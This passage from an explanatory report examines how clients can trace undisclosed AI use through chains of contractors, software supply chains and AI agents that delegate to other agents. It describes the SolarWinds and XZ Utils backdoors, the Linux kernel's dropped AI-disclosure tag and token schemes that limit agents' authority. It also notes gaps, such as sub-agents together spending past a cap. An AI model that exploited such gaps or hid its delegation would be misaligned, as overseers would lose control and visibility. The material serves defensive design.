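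If the research firm were the ministry's subagent, it could therefore owe the ministry an answer about the chatbot even though the two have no contract, which would be an exception to privity. But a firm that writes a chapter is usually not a subagent. An agent has to act on the principal's behalf and under its control, as a broker does when negotiating a purchase. A supplier that delivers a finished text for a fee normally does neither. The rule is most useful where the middle party represents the client, and least useful for the reports and articles in which undisclosed AI use has come to light. A chatbot cannot be a subagent because it is not a person, so its user has to answer for what it writes.

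Holding the prime contractor liable also changes whether it benefits from asking about AI. In the earlier example, the research firm did better by not asking, because exposure cost it 300 if it hadn't known about the AI use and 800 if it had.

Now suppose the firm is strictly liable, so it must pay the full 800 whether or not it knew. At the same 10% chance of exposure, not asking costs 80 on average, the same as asking and keeping quiet. If asking leads the firm to check the table and fix even one costly error, asking is the better choice. Strict liability can therefore give a middle party a reason to find out, but it may still keep what it learns from the client, since disclosure costs 100 in the example.

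### Europe's rules for personal data and finance

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, sets stricter terms for a chain of contractors. Under the GDPR, the controller is the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a party that handles the data on the controller's behalf. Suppose some of the eighty studies are unpublished and include interviews with named villagers. If the ministry is the controller, the consultancy is its processor, and Article 28 restricts how the consultancy can pass the interviews on.

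The consultancy needs the ministry's written authorisation before it involves another processor. The authorisation can name a specific firm or be general. If it is general, the consultancy must announce each planned addition or replacement so that the ministry can object. In either case, the consultancy must impose the same data protection duties on the new processor by contract. If that processor fails in these duties, the consultancy remains fully liable to the ministry. The same rules apply at each further step down the chain, so the research firm would need authorisation to email the interviews to a freelancer, and the freelancer would need it to pass them to a chatbot company.

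In an October 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain readily available. On this reading, the ministry should be able to look up the freelancer and the chatbot company. None of the procurement terms above gives it a list that complete.

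But Article 28 applies to personal data, whether or not AI is involved. It would apply equally if the freelancer sent the interviews to a human translator, but not if the studies contained only anonymous statistics, however much of the table the chatbot wrote. It is also a poor fit for consumer chatbots, because the freelancer may have clicked through terms that let the chatbot company use conversations for its own purposes, which would make it more than a processor. The freelancer would then have given the interviews to an outsider without the required contract.

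The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy digital services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must state whether the provider may subcontract it and under what conditions. A more detailed 2025 regulation requires the provider to monitor its subcontractors and ensure that the financial firm has the same rights to inspect and audit them as it has for the provider.

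For example, a bank might buy a fraud detection service from a company that runs it on another company's language model. If the provider wants to make a material change to its subcontracting, such as switching to another supplier's model, it must tell the bank in advance. It can make the change only if the bank approves or doesn't object within the notice period. The bank can end the contract if the provider ignores an objection or subcontracts work without permission.

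The draft of that regulation went further and would have required banks to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors themselves, as the EU's financial supervisors wanted. In January 2025 the European Commission rejected the article containing this requirement because it exceeded what the Act allowed, and the final text omits it. Banks must still consider the length and complexity of the chain when they assess the risk, but the provider does most of the monitoring. This probably avoids much duplicated work, but the bank, like the ministry, depends on the provider for information about the provider's own suppliers.

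DORA would not help the ministry even if it were a bank, because the Act covers digital and data services that a provider supplies continuously through its systems. A single report from a consultancy is not such a service, even if somebody wrote part of it with a chatbot.

### Signing for other people's work

American courts take another approach, which does not depend on anyone disclosing AI use. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court described this as a personal duty that a signer cannot leave to a trusted colleague. The lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* did roughly that when each firm assumed the other had checked the outline.

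Whoever signs a court filing has to check the decisions it cites, whether they came from a chatbot or a trainee, so some judges consider a special AI rule unnecessary. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed in 2023 that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected.

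A ministry could copy the idea by requiring a named person at the consultancy to sign a statement that they, or somebody they supervised, had compared every row with its study. This would be better than a promise that nobody used AI, because the ministry could test it just by opening ten studies and checking whether the figures match. The signature also gives the consultancy a reason to ask the research firm how it made the table, since rows written by a chatbot may need more careful checking.

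Rule 11 works as well as it does because the other side has a strong interest in finding mistakes and a judge can impose penalties. Most consultancy reports have no opponent reading them. Even in court, the rule gives little guidance on how much each lawyer must check when several sign, and judges have treated the signers differently. The Delaware judge, for example, spared the local counsel. The rule also doesn't require lawyers to tell the client which parts came from AI, so a fully checked brief complies even if the client paid for forty hours of research that took two.

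### Clauses that nobody checks

All these rules give the middle party duties that it may carry out only on paper. Public Contracting Institute's *Mandatory FAR Flow Down Clauses and Best Practices* (2024), a set of training slides, explains that a prime contractor in US government contracting must read each clause to see whether it should go into subcontracts word for word or only in substance. This takes time, so sending every supplier the whole list is tempting.

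NEOTech's *FAR / DFAR Supplier Flow Downs* (2025), a manufacturer's standard list for its suppliers, includes clauses on export controls, pricing data and the pay of former defence officials. Any that do not apply to the job are "self-deleting", so the supplier must work out which ones remain. This protects the manufacturer from omitting a clause by mistake, but a small supplier may well sign without reading most of the list.

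GSA's AI clause, which also has no effect on contracts it does not cover, could easily end up on such lists. A freelancer who found it among a hundred other terms would have to decide whether a chatbot was part of a product the government was buying. Even if the freelancer guessed wrong, the consultancy would have a signed contract showing that it had passed the clause on.

An audit right is meant to prevent this. It lets one party inspect another's records, and sometimes its premises, to check that the other party kept its promises. The GDPR requires processors to allow audits by the controller, and DORA gives banks a similar right over important providers. The ministry could write an audit right into its contract and require the consultancy to obtain the same right over the research firm and the freelancer. An auditor could then ask for drafts, invoices and chat histories.

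The right changes behaviour only if somebody uses it often enough. In the earlier example, silence paid as long as the freelancer's chance of exposure was below 12.5%, and in the ministry's chain it was 5%. Suppose that the research firm audits one job in twenty and that an audit reveals hidden AI use half the time. The chance of exposure rises to

1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 7.4%,

and the freelancer still does better to say nothing. The firm would have to audit about one job in six to change this. Few firms would do that for a freelancer's table, especially if a bad result meant extra work for themselves.

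A small client has little power to insist on inspecting a big AI company. In 2022, European data protection authorities examined how about a hundred public bodies used cloud services. They reported that these bodies often struggled to negotiate terms with the big providers and to keep control of the providers' subcontractors. Clients with so little leverage often accept an outside auditor's certificate instead of inspecting the supplier themselves. The certificate may show that the company protects its data centres, but it doesn't show what a freelancer typed into a chatbot.

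A contract can also impose a larger loss, but this deters the other party only to the extent that they can pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem. Suppose the research firm adds a penalty of 5,000 to the 800 that exposure already costs the freelancer. With a 5% chance of exposure, silence would cost the freelancer 0.05 × 5,800 = 290 on average, more than the 100 that disclosure costs. But if the firm can collect only 700 from the freelancer, exposure costs at most 1,500 and silence costs 75 on average, so silence is still cheaper than disclosure.

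If the bad table costs the ministry 200,000, the ministry can claim the money from the consultancy, which can try to recover it from the research firm. If the research firm goes bankrupt with 30,000 left, the consultancy bears the other 170,000. This result is tolerable for the ministry and gives the consultancy a good reason to choose its subcontractors carefully. But if the consultancy is itself a small company with few assets, or its contract caps what it can owe, the ministry may recover very little even under full liability. Compulsory insurance would help cover the loss, but to set a sensible premium, an insurer would have to ask who was using AI, and it would rely on the same people as the ministry for answers.

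## How software supply chain security traces work done by others

Contract terms mostly leave the ministry relying on what people further down the chain choose to report. Software companies had this problem long before chatbots. Most programs contain components that the seller did not write, and those components depend on code written by other people. A company that sells payroll software might use a free library to handle dates, and that library might need four others, each written by a volunteer the company has never heard of. A change to any of these libraries can reach the company's customers with the next update.

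The company can't manage these people by contract, because its only agreement with them is usually an open-source licence, which lets anyone use the code and disclaims all liability. Engineers have therefore developed records that accompany the software, so a customer can check some facts about its origin without asking everyone involved.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds, an American company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, hid malware on the system used for Orion's build, the step that turns source code into the finished program. When a build began, the malware swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards, so developers who read the source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the corrupted updates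 as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from the signer's key and that the file has not changed since. The signatures on the Orion updates were genuine because the intruders had altered the updates before the company signed them.

XZ Utils is a free compression tool found on most Linux computers. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful fixes to its overworked maintainer. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that the project was moving too slowly, and the maintainer gradually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish releases. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer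 at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. He investigated and reported the backdoor before most systems had installed the new versions.

At SolarWinds, somebody tampered with the work of honest developers before it reached customers. Jia Tan, who put the malicious code in XZ Utils, was entitled to publish and sign its releases and didn't need to break in. Part of that code was in the published release but missing from the project's public source code, so a user who compared the two could have found it. However, Jia Tan could also have added it to the public code and hoped that nobody would read it closely.

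Both failures can occur in the ministry's chain. A reseller that swaps the freelancer's model is tampering with the process, since the freelancer may be using the substituted tool honestly. A freelancer who hides their use of a chatbot is much more innocent than Jia Tan, but the cases are similar because the research firm did give this person the job and the table did come from them.

### Lists of components

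In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that programs use to keep logs. Many organisations didn't know whether they were using it, because it was often hidden inside products they had bought. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to solve this problem. It is a machine-readable list of a program's components, ideally with each one's version and supplier, and a customer can search it for "Log4j" in seconds.

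Developers usually generate the list with a tool, which typically reads the files where they declare what their code needs. The files may give only a version range, such as "version 2 or later", and may omit code that somebody copied from elsewhere.

The resulting lists are often poor. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that as few as 7.84% to 12.77% of the packages detected by different tools matched. The tools' results also differed from those of their own earlier versions, and they identified the packages' licences correctly less than 20% of the time. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that most such studies find problems with accuracy. One study it describes compared the lists that four popular tools produced for 7,876 projects.

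*Beyond Compliance* (2026) examined the component lists that GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, generates automatically. The lists covered many components but lacked supplier information and had incomplete version numbers. If a component's version is missing, a program that searches the list for known flaws must either warn about every version of the component or ignore it. The missing supplier matters more for tracing work. In the ministry's chain, the equivalent would be a list of chapters and tables that doesn't name who produced them.

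An attacker can also alter what appears on the list by exploiting weaknesses in the tools. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes "parser confusion", an attack that exploits a tool reading a file differently from the program that installs the software.

Even a perfect SBOM would not reveal AI use, because it lists the components of a program and not the tools used to write them, such as a chatbot that a programmer asked to write a function. To learn about tools, a customer needs a record of how the software was made.

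### Grading the record of a build

A provenance record for a build shows which source code went in, which service did the building and what came out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a scheme that Google introduced in 2021, grades such records by how hard they are to fake:

- Level 1 requires only that a record exists. The developer can write it, and it needs no signature.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record.
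- Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the people whose code it builds.

At level 3, a developer who wants to falsify the record of a build has to break into the build service. Intruders who control the service, as they did at SolarWinds, can still make it sign a false record. The scheme therefore works best when a few well-defended services build everyone's software.

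A level 3 record offers less protection against someone like Jia Tan. If a maintainer puts a backdoor in the source code, the record will accurately show that the service built the program from that code. SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, and the highest requires a second trusted person to review every change. That requirement would at least have forced Jia Tan to get the backdoor past somebody else.

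By these standards, the freelancer's own note about the chatbot would be a level 1 record. To reach level 3, somebody else would have to record how the table was made, in a place the freelancer could not influence. The chatbot company could help by signing a log of its answers. The log would be good evidence that the freelancer had used this chatbot, but a freelancer who produces no log may have used a different chatbot.

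This method suits software builds because an isolated computer can do the whole job. It suits freelance work less well, because someone working at home could use AI on a phone beside the keyboard.

### A signed plan for the ministry's report

SLSA's build levels cover a single step, while a tool called in-toto (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) covers the whole sequence. Before the work begins, the party in charge signs a plan, called a layout, that specifies the steps, who may carry out each one and how the outputs of one step feed into the next (CNCF, *in-toto Joint Security Assessment*, 2019). CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects for cloud computing, listed the monitoring company Datadog as an early user.

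A layout for the ministry's chapter on earlier research might look like this:

| Step | Who may sign | Files in | Files out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Research firm's editor | Search list | Eighty studies |
| Extract | Freelancer | Eighty studies | Table |
| Check | Research firm's editor | Eighty studies and table | Corrected table |
| Write | Research firm's author | Corrected table | Chapter |
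| Assemble | Consultancy | All chapters | Report |

The ministry would not know the freelancer when it signed the plan. in-toto allows for this by letting whoever is responsible for a step supply a more detailed plan of their own. The ministry could name the consultancy, which could name the research firm, which could name the freelancer. Each name is a public key, so the consultancy could in principle keep its suppliers' identities to itself.

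A small program computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each file before and after the freelancer extracts the data. This short string of characters changes completely if anyone alters even a comma in the file. The freelancer then signs a record containing eighty fingerprints for the studies and one for the table.

On delivery, the ministry's computer checks the signatures on the plan and on the five records. It also checks that the table the freelancer signed has the same fingerprint as the table the editor received, and does the same for each later handover. Finally, it compares the fingerprint of the delivered report with the one the consultancy signed.

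The ministry would learn some useful things about the work, but very little about the chatbot:

| What happened | Would the records show it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody changed a figure between two steps | Yes, because the fingerprints would not match |
| The editor skipped the check | Yes, unless the editor signed a record anyway |
| The freelancer gave the job to a friend | No, if the freelancer signed the friend's table |
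| The freelancer pasted studies into a chatbot in a web browser | No |
| A reseller swapped the chatbot's model | No |
| The freelancer ran a script that sent the studies to a model | Yes, if they ran the script through the recording program |
| The freelancer left a file of chatbot answers in the project folder | Yes, if the plan forbids files that it does not list |

The last two rows would catch only a careless or fairly open freelancer, because someone who pastes all eighty studies into a chatbot can sign records with the same fields as someone who reads them.

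A signature shows that the holder of a key vouched for a file and that nobody has changed the file since. The file may still be wrong, and its maker may have used a tool that nobody recorded. If the chatbot misread a study, a valid signature would show only that the ministry received the freelancer's file unchanged, including the error.

Requiring two people to do the same step separately works well for software builds. If two computers build a program from the same code and produce identical files, tampering on only one of them is unlikely. in-toto can require such a match. But two careful readers would almost never word eighty results identically, so their tables would have different fingerprints even if both were right.

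Torres-Arias and colleagues applied in-toto to 30 past attacks on software supply chains to show that it was effective. This is reasonable evidence about known kinds of attack, though the tool's designers chose and judged the cases. The in-toto specification includes the assumptions that no two developers will collude (or be deceived) and introduce a flaw together, and that the planned reviews and tests meaningfully check quality. The ministry's plan would not meet the second assumption if the editor only glanced at the table before signing.

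### Whether anyone signs, and whether anyone looks

Few developers sign their work unless they have to. In 2024 Taylor Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four public collections of software and AI models. They found that signing increased when a collection required it, and that news of attacks made little difference.

Voluntary signatures can also be useless in practice. In May 2023 PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, stopped accepting an older kind of signature called PGP. Over the previous three years, developers had uploaded about 50,000 of these signatures with 1,069 different keys, and outsiders could meaningfully verify only 36% of the keys. Even if every signature had come from a verifiable key, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time. The standard program for installing Python packages never checked them. PyPI has since introduced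 attestations that a build service can create automatically, with much less work for developers.

The US government tried to make software companies vouch for how they worked. In May 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack, a presidential order called for secure development practices. In September 2022, a memo required federal agencies to collect a signed form from their software suppliers. The White House approved the form in March 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The supplier had to state, among other things, that it kept provenance records for its own code and for other people's components as far as feasible. The form was a general promise about the company's methods, so an agency could not check it against a particular file as it could a signed build record.

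The requirement lasted less than two years after that. The Biden administration had wanted to write it into federal purchasing rules, but the Trump administration withdrew the instruction to do so, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts. The White House budget director cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Vought called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software. They may use the old form and write contracts entitling them to an SBOM on request, but they no longer have to do either.

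Steve Lipner, the executive director of the software industry group SAFECode, didn't find the form especially burdensome. His main complaint was that it covered only some of the recommended practices, and that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly follow them all and have the evidence to hand. If so, good suppliers could complete the form easily, but agencies learned little new about them from it. Its value would have depended on whether weaker suppliers improved their practices or just signed the form, and neither Vought nor Lipner gives figures on that.

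The European Union is making SBOMs compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with software in them, came into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as serious incidents, since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, including drawing up an SBOM that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies (the components it uses directly).

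If the same rule applied to the ministry's report, the consultancy would have to list the research firm but could leave out the freelancer. The ministry might not see the list, because the Act requires manufacturers to give theirs to the authorities on request but does not require them to publish it or give it to customers.

### Bills of materials for AI

The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. An SBOM in either format can include a model's name, version, known limitations and training data, and how its developers collected that data.

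This would help if the ministry bought a chatbot for jobseekers. The ministry could see which model the chatbot used, and a later change of model should appear in an updated list. But the supplier may have little to put in the other fields, because many AI companies reveal almost nothing about their training data. A firm that builds on another company's model can pass on only what that company has published.

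For the report on buses, an AI bill of materials has the same gap as an ordinary SBOM, because it describes a product that contains a model and the report doesn't contain one. CycloneDX also has a place to describe how a product was made. The freelancer could list the chatbot there, but only if they chose to.

### Labels on AI-written code

Many open-source projects now ask contributors whether they used AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examined 118 projects' AI policies and found that 60 (51%) required disclosure. A larger study, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), found the requirement in 137 policies, or 48.8%. Another 4.6% stated that disclosure was not required, and the rest gave no explicit guidance. The Python project says it appreciates disclosure but does not require it.

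These figures describe rules, and the best evidence on whether contributors follow them comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Thousands of people propose changes to the kernel, called patches. The maintainer of the relevant part of the code reviews each patch and passes it up, often through other maintainers, to Linus Torvalds, who started the project. The contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and people who handle the patch along the way add their own.

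In early 2026 the Linux kernel project added a second line for AI, an "Assisted-by" tag. Under the original version of the project's *AI Coding Assistants*, contributors were to include the name of the AI tool and the model version in the tag. Leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work", according to an accompanying rule.

Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording which model was used. The project could find the affected code if a court ruling cast doubt on the copyright status of one model's output, or if a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet couldn't say whether either use would ever matter.

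By July several developers wanted to weaken or drop the rule. One of them, Jeff Layton, objected that people did not follow it consistently, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody knew what the data was for. The project first shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). While discussing that change, Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. A contributor could therefore disclose everything and still have the label disappear at the next step, like the freelancer's note in the research firm's files.

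Another developer in the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had taught an AI agent to record what it had done, such as design, writing code or testing. This would help a reviewer more than the model's name would, just as it would help the ministry to know which rows to check.

At a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026, about 30 leading kernel developers agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN, which found the tag on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the version then in development, or about 10%. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models, though they may not have used them for every patch. If they used them for half their patches, and all contributors sent in about the same number, 45% of the changes would have involved AI, and fewer than a quarter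 of those would have carried the tag.

Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit using the tools. The freelancers who hide AI use from clients have similar motives, though most kernel developers don't risk a lower fee for a patch by disclosing it.

The people receiving the patches did little with the tag either. Few maintainers asked contributors about AI, and Corbet told the meeting that the project should enforce the rule or abandon it. In September Torvalds had joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test release. The tag could have helped to show whether it was, but *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) points out that nobody checked. Because so many labels were missing, counting them would have given only a minimum for the number of patches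 made with AI.

The tag had defenders. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, found it useful in July, though Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that he had changed his mind by October. Laurent Pinchart argued that the project should state what it expects even if some people ignore it. At the meeting, Thomas Gleixner half-joked that a "Not-assisted-by" tag would be better, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help in deciding whom to spend time on. But people who used AI could add that tag too, and honest freelancers face the same problem when they try to prove that they didn't use AI.

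The current Linux kernel guidance no longer asks for the tag. A separate document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, still asks contributors to disclose which tools they used and for which parts. Participants at the meeting suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers would then see it when they need it, but it would not necessarily enter the code's permanent history. A critical blog post, LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), objects that it will be hard to tell whether a later defect came from AI. Public archives keep the letters, but somebody would have to match each defect to the right letter and rely on its author having disclosed any AI use honestly.

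AI also helps review patches. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) describes a bot that examines patches. Posch also reports that developers are running several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. Several models should filter out more false alarms than one. But they may share blind spots with the model that wrote the patch, and without a label showing that AI wrote it, a human reviewer has less reason to suspect shared blind spots.

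AI agents are not allowed to add the "Signed-off-by" line. A person has to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility. Torvalds wants contributors to understand what they submit, whichever tools they used, and a maintainer can test this fairly well by asking questions about the patch. The ministry can't question its freelancer this way because it doesn't know who the freelancer is.

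## How AI agents pass authority and records to the agents they hire

Signed records should suit AI agents better than they suit a freelancer at home, because one agent hires another by sending it a message through software. That software could attach the client's name, a spending limit and a signature to every message, but this is rare in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented systems can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

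### How one agent hires another

In the simplest arrangement, all the agents run inside one system. A coordinator agent receives a task, divides it up and starts several sub-agents, which may be copies of the same model with different instructions. One deployer runs them all, so it can log every handover.

Agents can also hire agents that other companies run. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in 2025. A deployer puts a file called an "Agent Card" on its website, listing the agent's name, skills and login requirements. A coordinator elsewhere reads the card and sends the agent a task. The deployer can sign the card, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that no third party confirms where the agent's model came from or whether the agent behaves as described.

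The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools such as search engines and databases. A tool may itself use another AI agent, and the agent that calls the tool may have no indication of this.

Tool use is widespread. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. There is less evidence on how often companies' agents hire each other through A2A. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, one participant said that MCP and A2A already manage agents' conversations at scale, but the meeting's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give no figures.

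Agents' credentials are often crude. An API key is a password for programs, and whoever holds it can use the service. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having an identity of their own. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which checked who was calling. MCP now offers an optional login system. But in August 2026, *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still described people sharing their own passwords with agents as a common pattern. Some companies are further ahead. The payments company Block, for example, already uses a full set of identity standards for agent credentials in production.

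### What gets lost over three links

In an invented example, a researcher at the research firm asks its coordinator agent to fill in the table of eighty studies. The researcher tells the coordinator to keep unpublished interviews inside the firm, mark any hard-to-read figure and spend at most $5. The coordinator hires another company's extraction agent for twenty scanned studies. The extraction agent starts a download agent, which fetches the studies from a library that charges for them.

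With shared keys and free-form messages, much of this information can disappear on the way:

| Link | Whose name the receiver sees | What remains of the instruction | What limits access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to coordinator | The researcher's | All of it | The coordinator's settings |
| Coordinator to extraction agent | The research firm's | "Extract the method and main result from these studies" | Nothing, because the firm's key opens the whole project folder |
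| Extraction agent to download agent | The extraction company's | A list of twenty titles | The company's own library account |

The library sees a customer downloading twenty studies and has no way to know about the researcher or the $5. The extraction agent is never told to mark figures that are hard to read, so it may enter a guess. It can also open the interviews, because the key gives it access and nobody told it not to.

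Better credentials can preserve the researcher's name and the limits on access. The shortened instruction is harder to fix, because the coordinator has to write new instructions for each agent it hires.

### Naming the whole chain

OAuth is the standard that lets someone connect an app to their online calendar without giving the app their password. An authorization server issues the app an access token, a piece of data that the app shows to the calendar service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) extends OAuth to longer chains by letting a program that has received a token swap it at the authorization server for one that works at the next service.

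The server can issue the new token in two ways. Under impersonation, it names only the researcher, and the library cannot tell that an agent is acting. Under delegation, it names the researcher as the subject and the agent as the current actor, in a field called "act". Each "act" can contain another, so one token can list the whole chain:

```
{
  "sub": "researcher@firm.example",
  "aud": "library.example",
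  "scope": "download",
  "act": {
    "sub": "download-agent.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "extraction-agent.example",
      "act": { "sub": "coordinator.example" }
    }
  }
}
```

Here "aud" is the service that should accept the token and "scope" is the permitted action. The outermost actor is the download agent, which is making the request now, and the innermost is the coordinator, which acted first.

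The standard restricts the use of this record, although it looks like the one the ministry lacks. When the library decides whether to allow the download, it must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the library has banned the research firm's coordinator for downloading too much, it can see the coordinator's name in the token and log it, but may not refuse the request for that reason. The list is therefore much more useful for investigating a problem afterwards than for preventing one. A separate field, "may_act", can name who is allowed to act for the researcher, and the authorization server can check it before issuing a token.

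Cancelling the researcher's original token does not necessarily cancel the tokens that agents obtained by exchanging it. The new tokens can carry narrower permissions than the original, but the standard leaves this to the server's policy.

The nested fields can hold a record of the original chain, but nothing guarantees that they will. Prakash therefore goes too far in writing that the exchange keeps no such record. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain over several exchanges. They propose six ways to do it, some of which disclose only part of the chain. The extraction company would probably prefer those if it wanted to keep its suppliers secret, and the research firm would again not know who did the work.

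Even with a complete list, the library may not be able to tell whether permissions have narrowed. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. For example, one company's token may permit "read project files" and another's "download full text".

### Tokens that holders can only narrow

A capability token builds attenuation into the token itself. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, writes the rule as

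σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ,

where σᵢ is the set of actions permitted at link i. Every agent may pass on all or part of its authority, but nothing more. With token exchange, an agent has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. It can narrow a capability token by itself.

An early version, the macaroon, dates from 2014. Anyone who checks a macaroon needs the secret used to create it, and could use that secret to forge others. Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless suggested building on macaroons for AI agents. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) instead uses a newer format, Biscuit, which lets anyone with the public key check a token but not forge one.

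An AIP token for a chain of agents consists of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the permitted actions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of further delegations. An agent that passes on the task adds a block naming the agent it is hiring, the purpose and any tighter limits. The service at the end of the chain checks all the blocks, and a request has to satisfy all of them, so an added block can only reduce permissions.

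For the research firm's task, the blocks might look like this, with spending limits taken from Prakash's own example:

| Block | Signed by | Agent that receives authority | Permitted actions | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Research firm | Coordinator | Search, download, email | $5.00 |
| 1 | Coordinator | Extraction agent | Search, download | $0.50 |
| 2 | Extraction agent | Download agent | Download | $0.10 |

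If the download agent tries to send an email, the request fails because blocks 1 and 2 no longer permit it. If the agent hires another agent and writes a limit of $0.20 into the new block, the token becomes invalid. The research firm could also have limited the number of delegations to two, which would have prevented the download agent from passing on the token at all.

The spending limit is a ceiling for each token and does not go down with each purchase. The coordinator could hire twenty extraction agents and give each a valid token with a limit of $0.50. Together, the agents could spend $10, twice what the firm allowed. The service that checks the tokens does not add up past purchases. Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents.

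Prakash calls these tokens "invocation-bound". An agent sends one with every call, but somebody who copies a token can use it for other calls until it expires. Prakash therefore recommends that tokens last less than an hour. When the work is finished, the agent can add a last block with the cost and a fingerprint of the result. By default, this block contains only the agent's own account of its work, but the agent that hired it or an outside auditor can check the result and add a signature.

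The tokens add very little delay. In one test, an agent hired another, and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Creating, passing on and checking the token took 2.35 milliseconds of a task that lasted about 2.75 seconds. Each extra delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token.

Prakash also made 600 attempts to cheat the system, 100 of each of six kinds, and AIP blocked them all. An ordinary signed token blocked four of the six kinds, including forged and expired tokens, but did not stop agents from delegating too many times or leaving out the purpose. This comparison favours AIP somewhat, because ordinary tokens have no rules on either point to enforce. AIP's rule about purpose is also easy to satisfy, since it accepts any non-empty text, such as "task". None of the attacks involved an agent misusing an action it was allowed to take.

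Attenuation does not always match how companies divide work. At the IETF meeting, Justin Richer said that what engineers call attenuation is often "an expansion of rights within a limited scope". The research firm might hire the extraction company because the company subscribes to journals that the firm cannot read. The firm cannot pass on access it never had, so the company has to use its own account. The firm's token then covers only part of the company's work for the firm.

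### Signing the output and the chain

Even a perfect access token does not show what an agent delivered, because the agent receives the token before producing anything. If a figure in the table is wrong, the extraction company could claim that somebody changed it after its agent sent the table. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) therefore proposes separate records for the output and for the chain of deployers behind it.

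The deployer's server computes a fingerprint of the output the agent releases and signs the fingerprint. The agent never holds the signing key, so someone who manipulates the agent cannot make it sign a false record. The research firm can later check that the bytes it received from the extraction company match the signed fingerprint. This works only if the company's server fingerprints and signs the agent's real output. As with in-toto's fingerprints, any edit to the table breaks the match.

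Liu and Yu compare three ways to record who hired whom:

- In a signed list, every record contains a fingerprint of the record before it. If somebody removes a record from the middle, the next one no longer matches. Only the deployer of the hired agent signs the new link.
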